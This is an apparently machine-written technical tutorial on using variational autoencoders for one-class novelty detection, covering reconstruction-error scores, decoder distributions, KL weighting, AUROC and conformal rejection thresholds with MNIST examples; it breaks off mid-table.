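# Rejecting unseen classes with one-class variational autoencoders: reconstruction error as a novelty signal and its limits

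## One-class rejection and the variational autoencoder

One-class classification means deciding whether an input belongs to a given class after training only on examples of that class. One method uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that compresses each input into a short code and reconstructs the input from that code. An engineer trains the VAE on the one class, then rejects new inputs that it reconstructs poorly. The method suits problems where one kind of data is plentiful and the other is scarce or open-ended. For example, a factory has many recordings of healthy motors, few of broken ones, and no list of all the ways a motor can break. The survey *One-Class Classification* (Perera, Oza and Patel, 2021) adds biometric uses such as detecting faked credentials.

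MNIST is a standard dataset of 70,000 grey-scale images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so it can be stored as a list of 784 numbers. Suppose a detector is trained only on the 4s, which are then the known class. It should accept a new 4 in unfamiliar handwriting and reject members of every unseen class, such as a 9, a 1 or a shoe from a collection of clothing pictures in the same format. It should also reject a square of random grey dots, which belongs to no class. Sub-types within the known class do not matter, so 4s with open tops and 4s with closed tops both count as 4s. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about a "not-hotdog detector", which should treat French and American hotdogs alike.

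### Why an ordinary classifier does not do this

An ordinary digit classifier computes ten scores, one per digit, and converts them into ten probabilities that sum to one. They sum to one even for a picture of a shoe, because the network has no output for "none of these". Yang and colleagues trace the problem to the closed-world assumption that all test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Classifiers can assign an unknown input to a known class with high confidence, so the highest probability is an unreliable measure of familiarity. Research on detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data, began with this measure because an unknown input might be expected to get low, even probabilities.

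A classifier trained only on images of the digit 4 can answer "4" to every input and make no mistakes on the training set. Perera and colleagues name two properties that a good internal representation should have here: compactness (images of one class lie close together) and descriptiveness (images of different classes lie apart). An engineer can check compactness with a training set of 4s, but not descriptiveness, because the set contains no images from other classes.

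Several research fields work on this problem under overlapping names. Perera and colleagues treat one-class classification and one-class novelty detection as the same thing, because applying a threshold to a novelty detector's score turns the detector into a classifier. Yang and colleagues place both in a wider family of problems, which they distinguish partly by the kind of change the system should detect. In a semantic shift, the input is a different kind of thing, such as a 9 among 4s. In a covariate shift, it is the same kind of thing with a changed appearance, such as a 4 from a poor scanner. Novelty detection looks for semantic shift and only labels each input as known or novel. In open-set recognition, the system must also sort the known inputs into their classes. OOD detection usually involves the same two tasks as open-set recognition and differs largely in how researchers build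 their tests. Open-set tests split one dataset, for instance into six known MNIST digits and four unseen ones, while OOD tests add a second dataset, such as photographs of house numbers for a model of everyday objects. Outlier detection is less closely related, because it starts from a single unlabelled dataset that already contains the odd cases. A later survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), keeps this scheme.

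The detector for 4s fits more than one of these categories. Testing it on the other nine digits is a standard novelty-detection benchmark, and testing it on shoes is common practice in OOD detection, but the model and its score are the same in both tests.

### The autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of two functions, both usually neural networks. The encoder $g$ maps an image $x$ to a short vector, the latent code, and the decoder $f$ maps the code back to an image $\hat{x} = f(g(x))$. Training adjusts the weights of both networks to make the output resemble the input, most often by minimising the squared difference

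$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

averaged over the training images. For a single image this quantity is the reconstruction error. No labels enter into it, which is why a training set with only one class poses no difficulty.

The method depends on the code being short. If the code were as long as the image, the two networks could learn to copy any input, and they would reconstruct a shoe as accurately as a 4. Michelucci (2022), in *An Introduction to Autoencoders*, warns that anomaly detection becomes impossible if the network learns this identity function. The usual remedy is a bottleneck. Michelucci trained autoencoders on all ten MNIST digits with codes of 64, 16 and 8 numbers. Sixteen numbers were enough to make most digits legible, and 64 gave clearly better copies, but with eight, the network reconstructed a 4 as a 9. The code must therefore be short enough that the networks reconstruct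 unseen classes poorly, but long enough that they reconstruct the known class well.

### From autoencoder to VAE

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the VAE, which keeps the encoder and decoder but gives them a probabilistic meaning. The VAE models each image as the result of two steps. First, a code $z$ is drawn from a fixed prior distribution $p(z)$, normally a standard Gaussian, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Then the decoder turns the code into a distribution over images, $p(x \mid z)$, from which the image is drawn. For black-and-white pixels, the decoder gives each pixel a probability of being white. For continuous values, it gives the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a Gaussian.

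The encoder works in the opposite direction. For a given image it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each entry of the code, and so defines a Gaussian $q(z \mid x)$ over the codes that could plausibly have produced the image. To obtain an actual code, the program draws standard Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and computes

$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot \epsilon,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. This roundabout way of sampling has a purpose. All the randomness sits in $\epsilon$, so the program can still calculate how a small change in $\mu$ or $\sigma$ would alter the result, and gradient-based training needs exactly that. Two passes of the same 4 through a VAE give slightly different codes and slightly different copies.

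Ideally, training would maximise $\log p(x)$, the log-likelihood of the training images under the model. The obstacle is that $p(x)$ is an integral of $p(z)\,p(x \mid z)$ over every possible code, and with a neural network as decoder this integral has no workable solution. The VAE maximises a lower bound in its place. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) derives the bound as follows:

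$$
\begin{aligned}
\log p(x) &= \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x)\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{p(z \mid x)}\right] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{q(z \mid x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{q(z \mid x)}{p(z \mid x)}\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line averages $\log p(x)$ over codes, which changes nothing because $p(x)$ does not depend on $z$. The second uses the definition of conditional probability. The third multiplies and divides by $q(z \mid x)$ and splits the logarithm. The last term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's approximation $q(z \mid x)$ is from the true posterior $p(z \mid x)$, the distribution of codes that the decoder and prior imply for the image. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical and is never negative, so the other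 term, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO), cannot exceed $\log p(x)$.

Writing $p(x,z)$ as $p(z)\,p(x \mid z)$ splits the ELBO into its two working parts:

$$\text{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

The first part is the expected log-probability of the image given its code. Kingma and Welling call it a negative reconstruction error, and for a Gaussian decoder with fixed variance it is just the squared error with its sign reversed, up to a scale and a constant. The second part, the KL term, measures the distance between the encoder's distribution and the prior. It is easy to confuse with the divergence in the derivation, which compares the encoder with the true posterior and which nobody can compute directly. The KL term has a simple formula when both distributions are Gaussian:

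$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right)$$

A code entry with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ adds nothing to the KL term, but it also carries no information about the image, since every image would get the same distribution. An entry with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ adds about 2.3. Training favors such an entry only if it reduces the reconstruction error by at least as much. The KL term therefore limits how much information passes through the code, even when the code has many entries.

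### The hypothesis and its history

Rejection by reconstruction error relies on the hypothesis that a model that has learned to compress one class will reconstruct other classes badly. *Anomaly scores for generative models* (2019) gives the usual justification. Real data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Most settings of 784 pixels look like static, and the 4s lie on or near a thin curved surface in that space, called a manifold. The autoencoder learns to reproduce points on the manifold. If we also assume that anomalies lie off it, their reconstructions should be distorted.

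The argument assumes that a network trained only on 4s will reconstruct 4s well and other inputs badly. Training directly supports the first assumption, because the objective rewards accurate reconstruction of 4s. But the objective has no term that penalises accurate reconstruction of a 9 or a shoe, so poor reconstruction of those would be a side effect of how the network generalises, and it often doesn't occur.

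The idea is much older than the VAE. *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification* (Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck, 1995) describes Hippo, a system that learned from examples of one class and classified new cases by how accurately it reconstructed them. *A Neural Network Autoassociator for Induction Motor Failure Prediction* (Petsche, Marcantonio and colleagues, 1995) describes an autoassociator, an older name for an autoencoder, trained on spectra from a healthy electric motor. In laboratory tests, the reconstruction error stayed small for healthy motors and was larger for one with a fault. The team then built a monitoring system around the autoassociator.

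Some years later, in *Outlier Detection Using Replicator Neural Networks*, Hawkins, He and colleagues used such networks to find outliers, and believed they were the first to do so. Their problem was slightly different because their training data already contained some of the outliers. They ranked records of network connections by reconstruction error, and all 2,211 intrusions among 567,497 web connections fell in the top one percent. The result is impressive, but each record had only three numerical features, which makes it much simpler than an image.

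In a small demonstration on images, Michelucci trained an autoencoder on 60,000 MNIST digits, added one picture of a shoe to the 10,000 test digits, and ranked all the test images by reconstruction error. The shoe had the highest error, 0.062. The next highest was 0.022, for a digit that could be a 4 or an unfinished 9. A shoe among digits is about the easiest case to detect, and Michelucci cautions that different images may stand out with a different architecture.

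An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, brought the VAE into this line of work. Their detector trains on normal data only, draws several codes for each test input, and rejects the input if the decoder gives it a low probability on average. They argued that this improves on a plain reconstruction error because it takes account of spread as well as distance. An anomaly might have the same average code as a normal input but a wider distribution around it, and a pixel that varies a good deal among normal images should count for less when the copy gets it wrong. (Their version of the ELBO derivation contains a slip: it gives the gap between the bound and the log-likelihood as the divergence from the prior, where the true posterior belongs.)

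### Two measures and a worked example

Evaluating a detector of this kind requires labeled test inputs and a novelty score, which is any number that should be higher for unseen classes than for the known class. Suppose three new 4s score 10, 14 and 25, while a 1 scores 12, a 9 scores 18 and a shoe scores 60.

The false rejection rate is the share of known-class inputs that the detector wrongly rejects. It depends on the threshold:

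| Reject scores above | 4s rejected | False rejection rate | Unseen inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | none | 0 | shoe |
| 16 | the 4 at 25 | 1/3 | shoe, 9 |
| 11 | the 4s at 25 and 14 | 2/3 | shoe, 9, 1 |

No threshold in the table is good. Catching the 1 means throwing away two of the three genuine 4s.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well the scores separate unseen from known classes, without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a random unseen-class input gets a higher novelty score than a random known-class input. Three inputs on each side give nine pairs. The shoe outscores all three 4s, the 9 outscores two of them (those scoring 10 and 14), and the 1 outscores only one (the 4 scoring 10). Six of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.67. A tie would count as half a pair. Perfect separation gives 1 and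 guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that unseen inputs tend to get lower novelty scores than known ones.

The name comes from a curve that plots the share of unseen inputs rejected against the false rejection rate as the threshold falls. In the example, the curve has heights of 1/3, 2/3 and 1 over three equal steps, so the area beneath it is again 0.67. Yang and colleagues instead score normality and treat normal inputs as the positive class, which gives the same value.

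In their MNIST experiments, which reverse the set-up of the running example, An and Cho trained a VAE on nine digits and tested whether it rejected the tenth. The AUROC was 0.808 when the absent digit was 4 and above 0.9 when it was 0 or 2. When the absent digit was 1, the AUROC was 0.136, so in about 86 percent of pairs the VAE scored the unseen 1 as more normal than a digit from the training classes. A plain autoencoder scored 0.135 on the same test, so the variational part of the model did not cause this failure.

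## Training on one class and computing a novelty score

An and Cho's MNIST results belong to one particular detector, with a code of 200 numbers and a score averaged over several random codes. Another engineer could choose a different code length, loss or score and get different results from the same images. For a detector of 4s, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Collect images of 4s and remove anything that is not a 4.
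2. Divide them into separate sets for fitting the weights, deciding when to stop training, setting the rejection threshold and final testing.
3. Choose the decoder's distribution over pixel values, which can be Gaussian (with fixed or learned variance), Bernoulli or categorical.
4. Choose the latent size, meaning how many numbers the code contains.
5. Choose the weight on the KL term in the training loss.
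6. Train the encoder and decoder together, and stop when the loss on held-out 4s no longer falls.
7. Pass each new image through the model and compute its novelty score.

MNIST's training portion contains about 5,800 4s. An engineer might use 4,800 of them to fit the weights, 500 to decide when to stop training and 500 to set the threshold, and keep the 4s in MNIST's test portion for the final test. The sets should not overlap, because the networks reconstruct their own training images slightly better than new ones. A threshold based on training images would be too low and reject too many new 4s.

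Steps 3 to 5 are hard to get right with only one class because held-out 4s give no information about other classes. The engineer therefore has to make these choices partly from general principles.

### Contaminated training data

Training reduces the reconstruction error of every image in the training set, whatever it shows. If the set contains fifty 9s that someone mislabelled as 4s, the networks also learn to reconstruct 9s, and the detector will accept more of them.

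Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured how contaminated training data affects detection, using sensor readings from a water-treatment testbed. They trained eleven detectors on normal readings, then retrained them after mixing in readings from periods of attack. They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught (1 is perfect). An ordinary autoencoder's score fell from 0.867 with clean training data to about 0.566 when the team added random attack readings equal to 10 percent of the normal ones. The score of an autoencoder that reads 30 consecutive time steps fell from 0.881 to about 0.440 with only 1 percent added. The team set every threshold on clean data, so the drops came from the retrained models. Neither model was a VAE, but a VAE's loss also rewards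 accurate reconstruction of whatever the training set contains.

Other kinds of contamination did less harm. Mild random noise on up to 10 percent of the normal readings had little effect. Some detectors also tolerated contamination much better than others. Principal component analysis (PCA) also scores inputs by reconstruction error but can only combine features linearly. Its F1 score fell by at most 0.045 from 0.813 on clean data, plausibly because a linear model is too inflexible to fit a small group of odd readings, while a neural network has enough capacity to fit them. The autoencoder outperformed PCA on clean data but did worse at the highest level of contamination.

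Checking every training example by hand is often impractical. In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) propose an automatic method for removing anomalies from training data when the amount of contamination is unknown. They train an autoencoder for only ten rounds and, after each round, measure the cosine similarity between every example and its reconstruction, which is high when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. For each example, they then compute the standard deviation of the changes in similarity from one round to the next. Anomalies should fluctuate differently from normal examples, so they run a standard outlier detector on these standard deviations and delete the examples it flags.

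Cleaning raised F1 scores by 11.2 percent on average across eight models and ten datasets, and it kept at least 90 percent of the normal examples. However, it deletes examples even from datasets with no contamination, and it works poorly when contamination is heavy. In a set of 4s, it could delete examples of an uncommon but genuine way of writing the digit, and the detector would then tend to reject 4s in that style.

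### The decoder distribution

The decoder's distribution determines how heavily the loss penalises a wrong pixel. For a Gaussian decoder that gives all $D$ pixels the same variance $\sigma^2$, the negative log-probability of an image is

$$-\log p(x \mid z) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + D \log \sigma + \text{constant}.$$

If the engineer fixes $\sigma$, the $D \log \sigma$ term never changes, and training depends only on the squared error and the KL term. A smaller variance makes the squared error count for more. Choosing the variance therefore amounts to choosing the KL weight. Minimising $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ gives the same solution as the ordinary ELBO with $\sigma^2 = \beta/2$. Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2020), in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders*, point out that people who tune $\beta$ by hand are in effect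 tuning the variance. (They also give the relation as $\beta/2$, but their printed loss halves the squared error, and for that loss it should be $\sigma^2 = \beta$.)

A fixed variance is simple and numerically stable, but a poor value seriously harms performance. Rybkin and colleagues trained VAEs with unit variance and five KL weights on photographs of house numbers. They scored the generated images by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when the images more closely resemble real ones. The FID was 44.5 at a weight of 0.001, 27.9 at 0.01, 28.3 at 0.1, 70.4 at the standard weight of 1, and 219.3 at 10.

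Learning the variance avoids this search. For any set of reconstructions, the best shared variance is the average squared error per pixel, so a program can compute it directly during training. In the house-number experiment, a single learned variance was equivalent to a KL weight of about 0.006 and gave an FID of 22.3, better than any hand-picked weight.

Letting the decoder output a separate variance for every pixel is riskier. The term $\log \sigma$ falls without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero, so training pushes a pixel's variance towards zero wherever the decoder can predict that pixel almost perfectly. This can happen, for example, with the corner pixels of MNIST images, which are nearly always black. Rybkin and colleagues found that such training often diverged quickly unless they set a lower limit on the variance. With the limit, per-pixel variances gave a better ELBO than a shared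 variance on photographs of faces, but the images were much worse, with an FID of 159 against 61. They suspect that the model concentrates on the few pixels it can predict well.

This imbalance also affects any novelty score that uses the learned variances. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. At a standard deviation of 0.0025, close to the lower limit that Rybkin and colleagues recommend, an error of 0.1 in a single pixel adds 800 to the squared-error part of the formula. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the same error adds 0.5. If the learned standard deviation is very small in the corner of a scanned 4, a speck of dust there could add more to the score than all the errors in the digit itself.

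The opposite failure can occur when the decoder outputs a large variance for an unfamiliar input, which reduces how much its errors add to the score. An error of 0.5 in one pixel contributes about 10.2 to the score when $\sigma$ is 0.1, but about −0.2 when $\sigma$ is 0.5.

A Bernoulli decoder outputs only the probability $p$ that each pixel is white, so it has no variance to collapse. For grey images, many programs insert the grey level $x$ into the same formula as if it were a probability:

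$$-x \log p - (1-x)\log(1-p)$$

With a Bernoulli decoder, a perfectly reconstructed black pixel adds 0 to the novelty score, but a perfectly reconstructed mid-grey pixel adds 0.69. An image with many soft grey edges therefore scores higher than a crisp one, even if the model copies both exactly. Rybkin and colleagues found that this decoder produced poor colour images, with an FID of 178 on faces.

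A categorical decoder gives a separate probability to each of the 256 possible values of a pixel, so it can represent a pixel that is probably either black or white but not grey, which a Gaussian cannot. No probability exceeds 1, so the loss cannot fall below zero and there is no collapse. However, the decoder needs 256 outputs per pixel, or about 200,000 for one MNIST image, and the formula does not encode that a value of 100 is close to 101. Its FID on the faces was 71.5. All these FID comparisons measure how realistic the generated images are, and a decoder that generates more realistic 4s may not be better at rejecting 9s.

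### Code size and KL weight

*Variational autoencoders for anomaly detection in choice modelling datasets* (Muñoz, Hess and colleagues, 2026) relates the limit on code length to the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which examples vary. If the code is longer than this number, the model can reconstruct anomalies as well as normal examples. Engineers rarely know the intrinsic dimension, and even a short code does not guarantee that the model will reconstruct unseen classes badly.

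The best latent size also differs between datasets. In *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues (2025) tried codes with 1/3, 1/24 and 1/96 as many numbers as the input. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the AUROC against clearly different images was 0.71 for the longest code, 0.79 for the middle one and 0.50, no better than guessing, for the shortest. On some of the other datasets, the longest or the shortest code did best. Their VAE was trained on several labelled classes, and these figures come from a score based on distances between codes, so they are evidence that latent size matters but don't show which size is right for a one-class detector.

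A KL weight that is very large or close to zero causes problems. If it is very large, the encoder outputs the same standard Gaussian for every image and the decoder stops using the code, which is called posterior collapse. The decoder then produces the same average 4 every time, so the squared error measures distance from that average, and a strongly slanted 4 can score higher than an upright 9. If the weight is close to zero, the VAE behaves like an ordinary autoencoder, and with a long code it can learn to copy its input.

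Muñoz and colleagues guard against posterior collapse by raising the KL weight gradually from 0 to 1 early in training. They also track the two loss terms separately, because a KL term near zero suggests that the decoder is not using the code. Rybkin and colleagues also tried raising the weight gradually but saw no improvement, so it may not help every model.

Averaging the loss terms instead of summing them can accidentally change the KL weight. The ELBO sums the errors over all pixels and the KL contributions over all code entries, but Rybkin and colleagues note that common implementations take averages. With 784 pixels and a 16-number code, averaging both has the same effect as summing them with a KL weight of 49.

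The exact KL weight may matter less for novelty detection than for image quality. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, trained VAEs on pictures of clothing with KL weights of 0.1, 0.5, 5 and 10, then used the estimated likelihood to reject MNIST digits. The AUROC stayed between 0.15 and 0.23, meaning that all four models usually scored digits as more normal than clothing.

### The basic scores

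A trained VAE offers several novelty scores at little extra effort. In the formulas below, a higher value always means a more novel input.

The simplest novelty score is the squared error, $S_{\text{SE}}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, where the decoder usually computes $\hat{x}$ from the mean code $\mu$. It needs one pass through the encoder and one through the decoder, but it is very sensitive to alignment. For example, if the reconstruction of a white vertical stroke 20 pixels tall and 2 pixels wide is shifted sideways by one pixel, 40 pixels are wrong and the squared error is 40. If the reconstruction instead omits the bottom half of the stroke, the squared error is only 20, although a person would consider this the worse mistake.

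An and Cho's reconstruction probability uses the decoder's whole distribution. With the sign reversed so that high means novel, it is

$$S_{\text{RP}}(x) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p\big(x \mid z^{(l)}\big), \qquad z^{(l)} \sim q(z \mid x).$$

The reconstruction probability needs one encoder pass and $L$ decoder passes, one per sampled code. With a fixed Gaussian variance and a single code, it ranks inputs exactly as the squared error for that code does. With learned variances, it divides each squared error by the variance expected for that variable. An and Cho stress that this helps with mixed data, where a plain sum would add errors measured in different units. They also argue that a probability is more objective than an error because 1 percent always means 1 percent. That holds for categorical variables, but for continuous ones the decoder outputs a density, which can exceed 1 and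 changes with the units of measurement.

(Their paper is inconsistent about the definition. The text defines the score as an average of log-probabilities, but the algorithm averages the probabilities themselves, so that one lucky code can dominate the result. One sentence also says that a high reconstruction probability marks an anomaly, while the algorithm correctly rejects low values.)

Adding the KL term gives an estimate of the negative ELBO, $S_{\text{ELBO}}(x) = S_{\text{RP}}(x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$. This takes little extra computation, because the encoder already outputs the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ used in the KL formula. The score rises when the reconstruction is poor or the code is unusual, but also when the image is visually complex, because small errors add up across the details. Matsubara, Hama and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Generative Model using Unregularized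 Score for Anomaly Detection with Heterogeneous Complexity*, warn that likelihood-based models overlook small anomalies in simply shaped objects for this reason. For example, a plain washer with a small crack could score lower than an intact gear with many teeth.

The ELBO is only a lower bound on the log-likelihood. An importance-weighted estimate, which Xiao and colleagues use as their likelihood score, comes closer by drawing $K$ codes and averaging before taking the logarithm:

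$$S_{\text{IW}}(x) = -\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p(x \mid z^{(k)})\,p(z^{(k)})}{q(z^{(k)} \mid x)}, \qquad z^{(k)} \sim q(z \mid x)$$

Suppose three codes give ratios whose logarithms are −100, −98 and −104. Averaging the logarithms, as the ELBO does, gives a score of 100.7. Averaging the ratios before taking the logarithm gives 99.0, because the largest ratio contributes most of the average. With one code ($K = 1$), the expected score is the negative ELBO, and as $K$ grows the score approaches the exact negative log-likelihood. Xiao and colleagues report that scoring takes about 0.3 seconds per image. A more accurate likelihood is not necessarily a better novelty score. The encoder may fit unfamiliar inputs less well, which raises their negative ELBO, and the importance-weighted estimate removes part of that penalty.

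The KL term can also serve as a score on its own, $S_{\text{KL}}(x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$. It requires the least computation of these scores because it needs only the encoder. It is high when the encoder places an input far from the centre of the prior or gives it a very precise code. It does not reflect anything the encoder discards, so a shoe that receives an ordinary code has a low KL term even though the decoder turns that code into a 4. After posterior collapse, the score is useless because it is zero for every input.

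Perceptual distances compare images by their features instead of their pixels. The best known is Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which passes the input and its reconstruction through an image-recognition network that someone else has already trained:

$$S_{\text{LPIPS}}(x) = \sum_{m} \frac{1}{N_m} \sum_{i=1}^{N_m} \big\lVert a_m \odot \big(\phi_{m,i}(x) - \phi_{m,i}(\hat{x})\big) \big\rVert^2$$

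Here $\phi_{m,i}$ is the normalised feature vector at position $i$ of layer $m$, $N_m$ is the number of positions in that layer, and the weights $a_m$ come from human judgements of which images look alike. LPIPS is less sensitive than squared error to tiny shifts and more sensitive to missing parts or changed texture.

Orglmeister and colleagues found that LPIPS generally detected OOD inputs better than squared error did, even when they had trained the VAE on squared error. Training on LPIPS as well usually improved the results further. Squared-error training blurred familiar and unfamiliar images alike, while LPIPS training preserved more of their content and made the reconstructions of OOD images look more distinct. LPIPS requires running an extra network on every input, which adds computation. That network was also trained on photographs of many other classes, so a detector that uses it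 no longer relies on the known class alone.

More elaborate scores, which run an optimisation for each input or bring in a second model, start from these same quantities.

### How the decoder variance can reverse a ranking

The negative ELBO adds the squared error to the KL term, and the decoder variance determines their relative weight. Suppose a model gives input A a squared error of 8 and a KL term of 20, and input B a squared error of 12 and a KL term of 4. The model reconstructs B less accurately but encodes it closer to the prior.

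With a fixed Gaussian variance $\sigma^2$, and leaving out the constant that all inputs share, the novelty score is $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 / (2\sigma^2) + \mathrm{KL}$. Suppose input A has a squared error of 8 and a KL term of 20, and input B has a squared error of 12 and a KL term of 4. A variance of 0.5 multiplies the squared error by 1, so A scores 8 + 20 = 28 and B scores 12 + 4 = 16. A variance of 0.1 multiplies it by 5, so A scores 40 + 20 = 60 and B scores 60 + 4 = 64, which makes B the more novel of the two.

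| Score | A | B | More novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 8 | 12 | B |
| KL term alone | 20 | 4 | A |
| Negative ELBO, variance 0.5 | 28 | 16 | A |
| Negative ELBO, variance 0.1 | 60 | 64 | B |

The order of the two inputs reverses even though their codes and reconstructions stay the same. At a variance of 0.125, both score 52. The example changes the variance only when computing the score. Retraining with a different variance would also change the networks, and therefore the squared errors and KL terms.

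In practice, the squared error often dominates the score. If A and B are MNIST-sized images and the average squared error on the known class is 10, the best shared variance is 10/784, or about 0.013, which multiplies the squared error by 39. A then scores about 334 and B about 474, of which the KL terms contribute only 20 and 4.

Default settings can have the same effect. Seldon's *Variational Auto-Encoder*, the documentation page for a ready-made outlier detector, lists a default KL weight of 1 and a decoder standard deviation of 0.05. The resulting variance of 0.0025 multiplies the squared error by 200 during training. The page also describes a probability-based score, but the detector currently supports only squared error, so it would rank B as more novel than A whatever the variance.

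### Two detectors from 2026

In *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs*, Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026) built a one-class detector for small targets at sea. The known class is clutter (radar echoes from the waves) plus receiver noise. They trained the VAE only on recordings without targets, using squared error plus a weighted KL term as the loss. The novelty score is the squared error alone. They prefer it because it takes little compute and avoids the difficulty of calibrating likelihoods for high-dimensional inputs. They set the threshold on separate target-free data so that 1 percent of clutter would raise a false alarm.

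In simulated Gaussian clutter, the VAE performed almost as well as the matched filter, the best possible detector for that case. On real recordings of the sea off South Africa, it did worse than standard radar detectors. Whitening the inputs improved its performance. For each distance from the radar, the team estimated a covariance matrix $R$ from echoes at neighbouring distances and multiplied the signal by $R^{-1/2}$, which gives its components roughly equal variance and removes most of the correlation between them. Squared error weights all components equally, so without whitening, the strongest parts of the clutter can hide a weak target. Even with whitening, the VAE alone did not beat the best classical detector. Combining the two gave the best results, and on one recording the combination detected 80 percent of targets at a signal strength 1 to 2 decibels lower than the classical detector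 needed.

Muñoz and colleagues made almost the opposite choices for survey data in which travellers choose between car, bus and rail. Their records mix numbers with categories, so the decoder uses Gaussian distributions with learned variances for travel times and costs, and categorical distributions for variables such as the chosen mode. They take logarithms of skewed variables first, so that long but legitimate trips do not look anomalous. Their score is the negative ELBO, which they use with its KL term because the model may reconstruct a strange record well while giving it a very unusual code. The reconstruction part is a sum over variables, so an analyst can see which variable made a record suspicious.

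The VAE learns from an unlabelled sample that already contains the anomalies, so this is not strictly one-class training. In a synthetic dataset with planted errors, a standard VAE found 30 percent of the errors, while the Mahalanobis distance, a classical measure that uses only the means and covariances of the variables, found 29 percent. The VAE found 48 percent when it also learned a vector for each traveller, which lets it compare a trip with the same person's other trips.

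## Setting the rejection threshold and keeping it valid

A novelty score only ranks inputs, so an engineer must choose a threshold for accepting or rejecting them. In a one-class problem, the engineer has to choose it without examples of what the detector should reject. Having no threshold is worse. *Unsupervised Consensus-Based Anomaly Detection for Spatiotemporal Malaria Incidence in Ghana* (Ansah-Narh and Asare Afrane, 2026) cites a district surveillance system that missed an epidemic in August 2016 because nobody had set an alert threshold.

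An engineer can control the false rejection rate using only known-class data. The usual method is to score a held-out set of 4s and set the threshold at a high quantile, such as the value that 95 percent of the scores fall below. About 5 percent of new 4s should then score above it.

The held-out 4s must be separate from the training set. Suppose 95 percent of the training 4s score below 20, but 95 percent of new 4s score below 23. A threshold of 20 might then reject 9 percent of new 4s. This problem would not show up in the training scores, because exactly 5 percent of them lie above 20.

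### The conformal threshold

A small correction to the quantile, known as split conformal prediction, turns this rule of thumb into a guarantee. With $n$ held-out scores and a target false rejection rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,000 scores and a 5 percent target, $1{,}001 \times 0.95 = 950.95$, so the threshold is the 951st smallest score. The detector rejects any input that scores above it.

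The proof needs one assumption, that the held-out 4s and the new 4 are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution satisfy this. Suppose first that no two scores are equal. The new 4's rank among all 1,001 scores is then equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,001. The detector rejects the new 4 only if at least 951 held-out scores are lower, so its rank must be 952 or more. Fifty ranks qualify, and therefore

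$$P(\text{false rejection}) = \frac{n+1-k}{n+1} = \frac{50}{1{,}001} \approx 0.04995 \le \alpha.$$

Ties can only reduce this probability, because the detector accepts a score equal to the threshold.

The 950th smallest score would give 51/1,001, or 5.09 percent, so the correction hardly matters with 1,000 scores, but it matters more with small samples. With 19 held-out scores, the threshold for a 5 percent target is the largest score. With fewer than 19, no finite threshold guarantees that target. A 1 percent target requires at least 99 held-out scores.

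The 5 percent is an average over possible held-out sets, so any one set may give a threshold that is somewhat too high or too low. For continuous scores, the false rejection rate from one set follows a Beta distribution with parameters $n+1-k$ and $k$. Its standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 scores, so most sets give a rate between 3.6 and 6.4 percent. With 100 scores, the standard deviation is about 2.1 points.

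The target rejection rate is also an average over all kinds of 4. If one 4 in ten has a closed top, the detector could meet the target while rejecting half of the closed 4s and none of the open ones, which would make it useless to people who write closed 4s.

The proof holds for any score, however bad, so it guarantees nothing about misses. The miss rate, which is the chance that an unseen-class input scores at or below the threshold, depends on a distribution that the engineer has no sample from. A detector that ignores the image and outputs a random number meets the 5 percent target, but it also rejects only 5 percent of shoes. A VAE can do worse on some classes, as An and Cho's did on unseen 1s.

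### Why most rejections can be wrong

Suppose a detector with a 5 percent false rejection rate receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1 percent belong to unseen classes, and rejects 80 percent of those unseen-class inputs.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
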